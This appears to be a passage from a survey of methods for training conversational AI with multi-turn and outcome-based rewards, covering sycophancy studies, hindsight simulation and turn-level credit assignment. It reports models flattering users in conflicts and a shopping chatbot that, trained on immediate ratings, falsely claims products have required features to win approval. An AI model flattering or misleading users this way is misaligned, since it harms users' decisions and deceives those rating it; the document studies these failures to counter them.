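A reply's reward is H before the reply minus H after the user responds. Another version instead subtracts H at the end of the whole simulated conversation. With five lists, the entropy can fall by at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, which happens if the lists share no films beforehand and are identical afterwards.

In one example, two replies to a person who wanted a comedy scored 0.9 and 0.8 for interactivity, but the first reduced the entropy by 1.73 bits and the second by 0.73. Bai, Liao and colleagues note that offering a few films and asking for the user's opinion can be as informative as asking about their taste. The reward depends only on what the assistant learns, so it can score questions and recommendations in the same way.

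They compared this reward with one modelled on CollabLLM's, which combined a point for recommending the right film, an interactivity rating and a small deduction for length. Llama-3.2-1B learned from the same pairs of replies under both rewards, and only the preference labels differed. Claude Sonnet 4 played users based on real conversations from two datasets. The table shows how often the assistant recommended the right film within five turns, and how many turns it took.

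| Labels used for DPO | INSPIRED: success | INSPIRED: turns | ReDial: success | ReDial: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.5% | 3.37 | 25.4% | 2.94 |
| CollabLLM-style reward | 26.6% | 3.12 | 30.0% | 2.86 |
| Entropy after next response | 27.9% | 3.07 | 31.6% | 2.75 |
| Entropy at end of conversation | 27.0% | 3.05 | 32.8% | 2.74 |

The differences between rewards are small. INSPIRED has only 99 test conversations, so a lead of 1.3 points is about one conversation. On ReDial, which has 1,036, the best entropy reward led to about 29 more successes than the CollabLLM-style reward. The entropy reward therefore did at least as well without an interactivity rating. Unlike the CollabLLM-style reward, it can also be computed without knowing the right film, which could make it valuable to a shop or streaming service that has no record of what a customer would have liked best.

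But entropy measures certainty, and an assistant can become certain of the wrong thing. If a user mentions one old western and all five lists then fill up with westerns, the reply that prompted the remark earns a high reward even if the user wanted a comedy tonight. This is the difference, described earlier, between information gain and the value of information. Bai, Liao and colleagues cite evidence that recommendations tend to be better when uncertainty is lower, but training an assistant to reduce its uncertainty might weaken that link.

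In 300 conversations between people, the entropy fell by an average of only 0.04 bits per turn. Either people learn little about each other's taste in a typical turn, or five lists from a small model are a noisy measure of how much they learn. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test other numbers of lists or ask people to judge the conversations.

### Anticipating the user's reply

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) had the assistant do part of the simulation itself. The assistant learns to predict how the user would respond to a draft, and uses the prediction to improve the draft before the user sees it.

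At each turn, the assistant chooses to ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed. If it writes a draft, it also writes the reply it expects from the user. That reply is then checked against a fixed set of rules for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the word "wrong". If there are any, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times. The user sees only the last version.

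During training, a simulated user responds to every draft, including those the assistant discards, and the assistant learns to predict these responses. At the same time, GRPO trains it on a reward for the final result of the conversation, minus at most 0.01 for the user's effort. There is no separate reward for interactivity or asking questions.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and used the larger Qwen3-32B as the simulated user. The table shows the share of mathematics problems solved, the share of code tests passed, and the overlap between the finished document and a reference, each scored out of 100.

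| Model | Mathematics | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO without drafts and predictions | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafts and predictions, but no training to predict | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because those models follow the same procedure and differ only in whether they learned to predict the user. The 4.1-point gain for code could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3. But learning to predict raised the score in all six comparisons, covering each task with and without the deduction for effort. It also reduced the number of replies the simulated user had to write by 8% for code and 17% for writing. These savings require extra computation, since one visible answer to a mathematics problem can take more than 9,000 tokens of drafts and predictions.

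Questions made up 0% of the trained assistant's choices in mathematics, 2.9% in code and 32.7% in writing. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the tasks leave out. The mathematics problems leave out nothing and the coding requests only a few details, but the writing requests leave most of the document unspecified.

The scoring probably contributed as well. In the earlier example, answering straight away and letting the user correct mistakes was better than asking unless each correction was penalized by more than 0.25. Here, the penalty for a whole conversation can't exceed 0.01, so showing a draft and waiting for complaints barely lowers the score. In mathematics, the conversation also counts as a success if any answer the assistant shows is correct, so a draft is another chance to succeed, while a question uses up one of only four turns.

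To test whether the assistant was asking too few questions, the researchers added a bonus for varying its choices. This raised the share of questions by 8 to 37 percentage points, and the task score fell in all six comparisons. The largest fall was 7.1 points, in mathematics. The falls in writing were at most 0.3 points and could easily be noise. Because the bonus encourages the assistant to choose more randomly, the experiment shows that extra questions can lower the score, but not that well-chosen ones would.

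The writing results are the best evidence here that rewarding only later success can be enough to keep an assistant asking questions. The assistant continued to use about a third of its choices for questions, although nothing in the reward favoured asking. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their method with CollabLLM's reward, and they name a study with human users as the most important next step. A person may find a wrong draft far more annoying than a penalty of 0.01 reflects.

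## Feedback given after simulated outcomes

A score for a whole conversation still misses any harm that comes afterward. A shopper may leave a chat pleased with a new television, then discover at home that it lacks the one feature they needed. A judge who read the whole exchange might give it full marks, because every reply sounded helpful and the shopper thanked the assistant. To score such advice properly, the judge needs to know what the user did with it and how that turned out.

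### Agreement that users rate highly

Models often tell people who ask about their own behaviour that they did nothing wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

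The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to a preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

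On seven-point scales, people who used the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

That difference in quality ratings is large enough to affect training. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in each group. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random user of the agreeable version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other version about 59% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts this to a reward difference of a little under 0.4, similar to the estimated penalty on questions in UltraFeedback. Training on ratings collected right after such chats would therefore push a model towards agreement and away from objections.

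The live chats don't show that the agreeable advice was wrong, because the participants' conflicts were ambiguous and the model took its assigned side whatever had happened. Two other experiments are more informative, because their 1,605 participants imagined being people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read an agreeable reply again felt more justified. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a critical reply.

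All three experiments compare agreement with disapproval, so they can't separate the harm of agreement from the benefit of disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because users often took them as approval. They measured intentions and letters within minutes of the advice, and didn't check whether anyone later repaired a friendship.

### Rating advice after its outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose waiting until the outcome is known before asking for a rating. Since real outcomes may take weeks and may hurt people, they simulate them. *Hindsight simulation* means showing an evaluator the simulated consequences of a conversation before asking for a rating. The full name of the method is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and its shopping version works as follows:

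1. A simulated customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and talks to a shop's chatbot. The chatbot can see a table of what each product offers, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying anything.
3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts events outside the chat, supplies the outcome. For example, the customer learns whether the television has 8K resolution.
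4. An evaluator compares two such visits and says which shop gave the better service.
5. The chatbot learns from these preferences through PPO or DPO.

In the standard method, which Liang and colleagues use for comparison, evaluators give their preference before the outcome. CollabLLM also simulates what happens after a reply, but only later turns of the same conversation, whereas Liang and colleagues' simulation continues after the customer leaves the shop.

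### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let z be the customer's state of mind after the chat, including everything the chatbot has led them to believe. Let s stand for the facts about the products, and let U(s, z) be the value of what a customer in state z goes on to do if those are the facts. The *foresight value* is what the customer expects to get:

V_foresight(z) = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z),

where b(s | z) is the probability that the customer assigns to each possible set of facts. The *hindsight value* uses the world model's probabilities, P(s), instead:

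V_hindsight(z) = Σ P(s) × U(s, z).

The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they buy. In the foresight value, it also determines how good the purchase looks. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by exaggerating how good a product is, even if the customer would have bought the same one anyway. Exaggeration can't raise the hindsight value unless it changes what the customer does.

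This only works if the world model's probabilities don't depend on what the chatbot said. To ensure that, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

### One purchase in numbers

The researchers measure the real value of a purchase, which they call *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

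In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Option A costs $1,807 and option B costs $1,475, and both can play them. Option C costs $953, but its description doesn't mention 3D. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that all three could play 3D films, so the customer bought C. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that C's 3D capability was unspecified, and the customer bought B.

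Suppose there is a 20% chance that C can play 3D films, and that a customer who hears the truth believes exactly that.

| What the chatbot says | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three play 3D films | C | 1.00 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.60 |
| A and B do, C is unspecified | B | 0.2 × (953 / 1,475) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.93 | 0.93 |

The false claim raises the foresight value by 0.07 and lowers the hindsight value by 1.53. An evaluator who hasn't seen the outcome would slightly prefer the chatbot that made it.

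The incentive to mislead is greater when no product suits the customer. In another of the study's examples, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. A customer who hears the truth leaves, expecting and getting 0, while one who believes the claim can expect as much as 1 but gets −1. The most useful reply here is to advise against buying, which is the shopping equivalent of an objection.

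### What the argument assumes

An independent world model can still be wrong. Suppose it gives option C a 90% chance of playing 3D films when the real chance is 20%. In its simulations, buying C is worth 0.80 and buying B only 0.68. Training would then reward the false claim about C because the claim persuades customers to buy C. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's mistakes, but it can still learn to steer customers towards options the model overrates.

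Independence is also harder to achieve outside shopping tasks, which have a product table separate from the chat. If a user asks whether to confront a colleague, nearly all the available information about that colleague comes from the conversation. The world model needs the conversation to simulate the colleague's response, but the assistant's confident claim that "she'll respect you for it" may then influence the result. Showing the world model only the user's messages would help, but some of the assistant's claims would still get through because users repeat what they have just heard.

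The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues assume that each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. If rewards at each step differ by at most D, stopping after N steps can misstate the difference between two ways of behaving by at most

D × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

This limit is 1.09 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50 when D is 1 and γ is 0.9. The formula covers only the steps the simulation leaves out, not errors in the steps it includes. A shopper can find out about 3D films on the first evening, but the effects of a quarrel may take months to appear.

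The main problem in the shopping example may be the evaluator's lack of facts rather than its lack of foresight. It prefers the false claim because it relies on the chatbot for product information. An evaluator with the product table could reject the claim without any simulation. The experiments didn't include such an evaluator, so some of the measured benefit may come from access to the facts, as with double-turn labels. Simulation would add more when every statement is true but the user still makes a poor decision.

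MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, relies on an overseer's foresight to keep a model from exploiting outcomes. The two arguments are compatible if the overseer has a reliable source of facts other than the assistant. Otherwise, the assistant can corrupt the forecasts that MONA depends on.

### Satisfaction and true utility in simulated shops

Liang and colleagues tested their method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. The customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be described as present or absent, or left unspecified. In some conversations the customer could see the prices, and in others they had to ask.

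The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as chatbots and used the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the customers' feedback and the outcomes. They collected 11,000 preference pairs for each setting, kept 1,000 of them for validation, and tested the chatbots on another 1,200 examples.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. *Partial hindsight* means the evaluator learns only some of the facts, such as whether the chosen product has the required feature.

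| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, chatbot's own model simulates outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would choose the chatbot with the worst results. Its customers would have done better to leave without buying. Since only unsuitable purchases score below 0, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell.

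When feedback was immediate, PPO harmed true utility more than DPO did, probably because PPO's repeated trials give the chatbot more chances to exploit the reward model's faults. With hindsight feedback, both methods reached the same true utility.

The third row shows that outcomes from a weaker model still helped, which is some evidence that the simulations don't have to be very accurate, at least when an outcome depends on a single listed feature. The researchers report the same general pattern for restaurants and courses, where immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, and hindsight feedback improved true utility.

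### Facts that the customer never learns

Even with hindsight, ratings stayed above true utility, partly because customers learned little about the products they didn't buy. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A had them, and the customer bought A.

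That purchase has a true utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81. The customer finds that the racks do adjust and has no reason to complain, so this chatbot gets as good a rating as one that mentioned B. Partial hindsight therefore discourages false claims about the product the customer buys more than it discourages hiding a better one.

*Oracle hindsight* gives the evaluator all the relevant facts. In the shopping tests, ratings and true utility rose together when the evaluator had this hindsight. A simulation can supply these facts because the researchers wrote the product table, but real shoppers seldom learn everything about the options they rejected.

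Objections have the same difficulty, because a user who drops a bad plan never sees it fail, so the benefit of the objection stays hidden. An evaluator who compares two visits can partly solve this, which a person rating a single conversation can't, because the evaluator may see another customer buy the unsuitable product and regret it.

### The study with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues also ran their shopping task with 200 people, using Llama-3-8B chatbots trained with DPO. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, chose whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated a regret rate from these decisions.

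| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants liked the two chatbots about equally, and the 0.05-point difference is well within chance for groups of 100. The simulated customers had given the misleading chatbot near-perfect ratings, whereas these participants just didn't notice anything wrong. Training on their immediate ratings would have done almost nothing to favor the honest chatbot.

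The gap after the outcome is large, but the study had only ten shopping scenarios. The researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so participants in the same scenario and group could read the same answers. The results are therefore less independent than those from 200 separate conversations would be, which makes the very small published p-values hard to trust. The hindsight chatbot's consistent advantage across scenarios is more reassuring.

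The participants also had no money at stake and didn't choose their own requirements. When participants are told that they must have 8K resolution, and then that their television lacks it, they have an obvious reason to lower the rating. Real buyers may decide they like the television anyway, or blame the manufacturer.

In a separate check, the researchers found that the simulated feedback matched the majority vote of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but an evaluator that matches the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

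### Results outside the shop

The researchers then tested whether training on shopping conversations had affected Llama-3-8B's behaviour outside shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, and TrustLLM covers several aspects of trustworthiness. All values are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: question answering | 57 | 50 | 58 |
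| HaluEval: dialogue | 58 | 57 | 62 |
| HaluEval: summaries | 58 | 51 | 60 |
| TrustLLM: average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 44 | 43 | 50 |
| TrustLLM: refusals to reveal private information | 62 | 58 | 71 |
| TrustLLM: change in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 68.5 | 70.0 | 66.7 |

Hindsight training gave better results than immediate feedback in every row. It also did better on TruthfulQA, where the model had to choose between a true and a false answer. On HaluEval, much of the difference arose because immediate feedback lowered accuracy, leaving it near chance on two of the three tasks. Hindsight training improved on the untrained model by only one to four percentage points.

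The improvement is small in the last row, which matters most for sycophancy. Training the model to be truthful about televisions seems to have done little to stop it from adapting its answers to the user's preferences. This is understandable, because a reply can take the user's side in a quarrel without saying anything false. To apply hindsight simulation to the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, developers would have to simulate the other person's reaction and decide what counts as a good result. The shopping experiments had a product table and a formula for both.

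### Later messages from real users

In real conversations, users sometimes return to report that the code crashed or the recipe worked, and a developer could use that message to label the earlier reply. This takes little effort because the message is already in the log. But users usually send their next message before they have acted on the advice. The customer who bought option C, for example, would probably thank the chatbot, so a label based on that message would be just another immediate rating.

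Most disappointed users may never return to the same chat. Suppose honest advice fails 10% of the time and flattering advice 40%, but only 5% of the users whose advice failed come back to say so. Users would then complain after 0.5% of the honest conversations and 2% of the flattering ones. A developer would need roughly 860 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If every user reported the outcome, about 30 of each would be enough.

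These invented figures also assume that both groups are equally willing to complain. Flattered users may be slower to blame the assistant, and a model could learn to steer users in ways that raise their later ratings. A complaint can be mistaken, for example if the user misread the instructions or the facts changed after the chat. Silence is even harder to interpret, because the user may have succeeded, failed or never tried the advice.

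### Ratings collected days later

Developers can reduce the guesswork by asking users again after they have acted. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that does this. It detects chats about subjects such as travel, shopping and homework, and asks for an immediate rating. It then looks in Gmail for an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation, and asks for a second rating if the email shares enough words with the chat.

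Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. The table shows how often the second rating differed from the first.

| Quality rated | Higher later | Lower later |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the changes were unfavourable to the model. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. But another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after consulting several research papers. Hindsight can therefore correct first impressions that were too harsh or too generous.

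The evidence is still thin. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and if nothing had changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The p-value for clarity was 0.068 even though all 29 changes were downward, which suggests the tests treated each participant, not each rating, as one data point. That is sensible, but with eight participants it leaves little statistical power. High first ratings also have more room to fall than to rise, and repeated surveys may have made people more critical.

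A related email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and BITE didn't measure whether the advice was objectively good. About 69% of the captured interactions concerned homework, so the study provides little evidence about conflicts or large purchases. Two days is also too short for many consequences to appear.

Participants supplied about nine paired ratings each and received between $40 and $100. At that rate, 11,000 paired ratings would require about 1,240 people for two weeks and roughly $50,000 to $124,000 in payments. Two other problems may be bigger obstacles than money. A user who books one holiday can't report how another would have gone, so these ratings wouldn't directly form preference pairs. The developer may also have replaced the model that gave the advice by the time the ratings arrive.

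Linking a chat to its outcome requires information about the user's life outside the chat. BITE kept browsing records on the user's computer and, with the user's permission, shared only those made between the chat and the email. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as choosing individual web addresses. BITE could not capture chats on mobile phones or events that left no trace in Gmail.

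### Training for longer-term benefit

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these difficulties don't justify relying on immediate approval. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode optimised and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Coding and summarising could continue to use immediate preferences, since users can usually judge those results straight away. For personal advice, they cite Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily followed an AI's advice but their well-being didn't improve.

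One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each reply separately would not show that delay.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to build a longer-term signal. The first, which needs the fewest resources, is to score replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging users to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to show that these features predict good outcomes in chats with AI. The second needs more resources and uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. The third needs the most, because researchers collect the real outcomes of whole conversations, then compare the conversations and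 prefer those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Follow-up data could be noisy, incomplete and intrusive to collect. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and propose asking only users who opt in and collecting as little information as possible. Developers would at first use follow-ups from days or weeks later only to evaluate models, and would train on them only after researchers had validated them. Opting in protects privacy, but people who volunteer may differ from those who mainly want reassurance, so the data could miss the users most affected by sycophancy.

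Another objection is that a model trained for well-being would impose someone else's idea of a good life. The proposed answer is to let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it or change modes. This safeguard is reasonable, but developers would still have to decide which later outcomes to reward. For example, a person who ends a friendship after advice from an AI might report feeling relieved two days later but regret it after a year.

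## Dividing a conversation's score among its turns

A conversation-level score is a single number given at the end. Training changes individual replies, so a training method has to estimate how much each one contributed to that score. If a user leaves satisfied after four turns, the clarifying question in turn 1 may have been the reason, or the answer in turn 4 may have been good enough without it. A reply's *turn-level credit* is the part of the score that the method assigns to it.

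Suppose a student asks a tutor for help with a quadratic equation. Afterwards the student tries a similar equation alone, and the conversation scores 1 if they solve it and 0 if they don't. The table gives an invented chance of success after each of the tutor's four replies, assuming the tutor then carries on as usual.

| Tutor's reply | Chance that the student succeeds |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
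| 1. Gives a hint about factorising | 70% |
| 2. Digresses on the history of algebra | 60% |
| 3. Points out a sign error in the student's attempt | 90% |
| 4. Praises the student | 90% |

For simplicity, the student's messages don't change these chances. The tutor opens with a hint in a third of such conversations and with a full solution in the rest. A full solution would have lowered the chance to 40%.

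The student succeeds in this conversation, so its final score is 1. An ideal method would credit each reply with the change it made: +0.20 for the hint, −0.10 for the digression, +0.30 for the correction and nothing for the praise. The final rise of 0.10, to a score of 1, was luck. A real method has only the conversation and its final score to work from, so it has to estimate these values.

### The same score for every reply

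The simplest method gives every reply in the conversation the credit

R − b,

where R is the final score and b is the average score of other conversations that began with the same request. This is the default in RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. GRPO also divides the result by the spread of the scores. In the example b is 0.5, so all four replies get +0.5, and training makes the digression more likely along with the hint.

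These mistakes average out over many conversations. Of the conversations that open with a hint, 70% succeed, so a hint averages 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.20, which is correct. The digression averages +0.10, but the tutor's usual replies at that point average +0.20, so training ends up favouring the usual replies.

This method takes many conversations. For an 80% chance of detecting that hints work better than full solutions, a developer would need about 40 conversations of each kind. The digression does less harm, so detecting its effect would take about 350 conversations with it and 350 without, all starting from the same point. The method doesn't require an extra model, though, or any simulated turns beyond the conversations themselves.

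### Learned action values

A model that predicts what usually follows a reply can remove much of this noise. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, train one on logs of finished conversations. When the only reward comes at the end, each logged reply gets the target

G = γⁿ × R,

where n is the number of further replies before the end and γ is a discount. The model learns to predict G from the conversation so far and the reply, much as a reward model learns from ratings. Its prediction estimates the action value, Q.

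With enough data and no discount, the model would predict 0.70 for the hint and 0.40 for the full solution. The hint would then get +0.20 relative to the average whether or not a particular student succeeded. If the model minimises squared error, it averages correctly over users who want different things. For the earlier request with a 60/40 split, it would learn 0.80 for the question and 0.54 for the direct answer, even though most preference pairs would favour the direct answer.

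The discount penalizes long conversations. Jiang and colleagues set γ at 0.9, so a success three replies after the hint counts as 0.73, and the hint is worth about 0.51. The full solution would still be worth 0.40 if it ended the conversation immediately. With γ at 0.8, the hint would be worth 0.36, less than the full solution.

The chat model then trains with ordinary single-turn GRPO, using Q as the reward for each reply. This resembles the short-sighted training that penalises questions, but Jiang and colleagues prove that it improves whole conversations. Call the current model π and the new one π′. Suppose that at every point a conversation could reach, the replies of π′ have at least as high an average Q as those of π, where Q assumes that π writes everything afterwards. The proof hands over one turn at a time:

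1. Let π′ write the first reply and π the rest. By assumption, the expected result is at least as good as when π writes everything.
2. Let π′ write the second reply too. The same assumption, applied at the point the conversation has now reached, means that the expected result can't fall.
3. Continue until π′ writes every reply. No step has lowered the expected result, so π′ does at least as well as π over the whole conversation.

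Training on single replies is therefore sound if each reply's score is its action value under the current model. Training on a judge's immediate ratings can fail, because π′ could get a higher rating at every turn while each of its replies makes the final result worse.

In practice, the proof's conditions hold only approximately. Training improves replies on average over the points it samples, not at every point. The learned values also contain errors. If the estimates for the hint and the full solution could each be off by more than 0.15, the full solution might get the higher estimate. Once the model changes, the old values still describe its previous version, so Jiang and colleagues collect new conversations and fit Q again in every round.

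The logs must also contain the replies that training compares, which is a problem for a model that rarely asks clarifying questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the model to vary its behaviour while collecting data, but learning the original model's values from such data requires a more complicated correction.

They tested the method on six negotiation tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B on both sides and four rounds of 400 conversations. It achieved the best discounted result in five of the six. It scored 0.70 when dividing a pool of items, against 0.58 for GRPO that ignored later turns, and 0.65 against 0.55 when negotiating a project. The two methods scored almost the same when selling second-hand goods (0.55 against 0.54) and dividing camping supplies (0.45 against 0.46).

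In four of the tasks, the main change was that the model reached acceptable proposals faster, because it asked for its partner's priorities and made a complete offer earlier. Nobody had rewarded it for asking questions. But the reward in several tasks was the model's own gain from the deal, so these results give little evidence of whether it would ask questions for its partner's benefit.

### Differences between two futures

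REFUEL, a method from Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, does without a separate model of action values. It compares two ways in which the same conversation could continue:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The researchers pick one turn at random. The model writes a second reply there, and the conversation runs to its end again.
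3. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, giving R and R′.
4. Training adjusts the model to minimise

( (1/η) × [log(π′(m) / π(m)) − log(π′(m′) / π(m′))] − (R − R′) )²,

where m and m′ are the two replies, π and π′ are the model before and after the update, and η sets the size of the step. The log ratios are the ones DPO uses as rewards, and the term that depends only on the conversation so far again cancels. Since the two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, R − R′ is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two action values.

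The true difference between the hint and the full solution is 0.30. A single comparison gives 1, 0 or −1, and the full solution wins 12% of the time by luck. If the model fitted the average difference exactly with η at 1, the odds of a hint would rise by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. The tutor would then open with a hint 40% of the time instead of 33%.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. They also trained versions that learned only from the last reply, or that started from stored conversations instead of the model's own. All four versions use the same form of update. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each to the untrained model, averaged over five turns.

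| | Stored conversations | The model's own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Learns from any turn, using the final score | 54.2% | 56.3% |

Looking ahead to later turns added between two and three points, and so did training on the model's own conversations. A second round of REFUEL raised the average only to 56.6%. By the fifth turn, REFUEL led last-reply training on the model's own conversations by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance with 500 test prompts. REFUEL trailed the much larger Llama-3.1-70B by 16 points on the first turn but led it by 3 to 4 points on the fourth and fifth.

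Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training data covers well, if the regression is accurate. The coverage condition is restrictive for clarifying questions. If the model asks 1% of the time where a better policy would always ask, the ratio between those probabilities is 100, and the regression-error part of the bound grows tenfold.

### Turn rewards learned from outcomes

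*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* trains a second language model to divide the score. The method, ITPO, gives a reply the reward

β × log(probability under the second model / probability under a fixed reference model).

The second model learns to assign these rewards so that their sum predicts the final score, after the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model converts the sum to a probability. Its training data has no labels for individual turns. The researchers add up the rewards of all the tokens in a reply because the rewards of individual tokens fluctuated widely during training, while the ranking of whole turns settled quickly.

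If the running total matched the log-odds of success exactly, it would start at 0, the log-odds of a 50% chance. The hint would then score 0.85, the digression −0.44, the correction 1.79 and the praise 0.

A second version, Norm-ITPO, turns these rewards into shares of the final score R:

credit for turn k = R × exp(reward of turn k / η) / Σ exp(reward of turn j / η).

With η at 1, the four replies get about 0.23, 0.06, 0.60 and 0.10. A very small η would give the whole score to the correction, and a very large one would split it equally among the four replies. If the student fails, R is 0 and every reply gets 0, so the algorithm can penalize a reply only by comparing it with replies at the same turn in other conversations.

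Dividing the score among turns could work against clarifying questions when conversations differ in length. For the 60/40 request, a direct answer that ends the conversation receives the whole score, which averages 0.54. A question followed by an answer succeeds 90% of the time, but the question receives only part of that score. In a first-turn comparison, the question beats the direct answer only if its share is above 60%, even though asking is clearly better. PPO can avoid this by adding up the rewards of later turns, but the GRPO and RLOO versions compare each turn's reward separately.

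In the study's "math tutoring" task, a simulated user holds a complete problem but reveals only parts of it, and the assistant has to draw out the rest and solve it. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved after training with two algorithms.

| How training divided the final score | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every reply | 29.1 | 26.4 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 26.6 |
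| Shares set by a language-model judge | 28.9 | 30.6 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 26.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 31.1 |

Plain ITPO solved no more problems than giving every reply the same score did. Norm-ITPO did better, but the 34% improvement reported for RLOO is in a score that combines accuracy with a deduction of about 5 points per 1,000 tokens. Higher accuracy accounts for 3.4 points of that improvement and shorter replies for 4.1.

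The researchers also asked three experts to pick the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's rewards matched 48 of the 64 choices, against 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, so a strong judge that reads the whole conversation may divide credit more like people do. The training experiments used a much smaller judge, because calling a large one would be slow and expensive.

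### Immediate and later progress

Emotional support is a setting where a judge can plausibly measure progress after every reply. In *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a judge tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs met, as a distance d in three dimensions, such as the need for understanding and the need for comfort. The immediate reward and the long-run return of reply t are

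r(t) = d(t − 1) − d(t),

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t + 1) + γ² r(t + 2) + …,

with γ at 0.95. MICA compares G(t) with the returns at the same turn in three other conversations that began identically. It compares r(t) with the immediate rewards at all turns of all four conversations. After dividing each difference by the relevant standard deviation, it averages the two.

Suppose a tutor opens one conversation with a hint, and a judge scores the student's progress after the four replies as 0, 0, 4 and 1. In a second conversation, the tutor opens with the full solution, and the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The hint has the higher return, 4.47 against 2, but the solution has the higher immediate reward, 2 against 0. With just these two conversations, averaging the normalized return and immediate reward gives the hint +0.18 and the solution −0.09.

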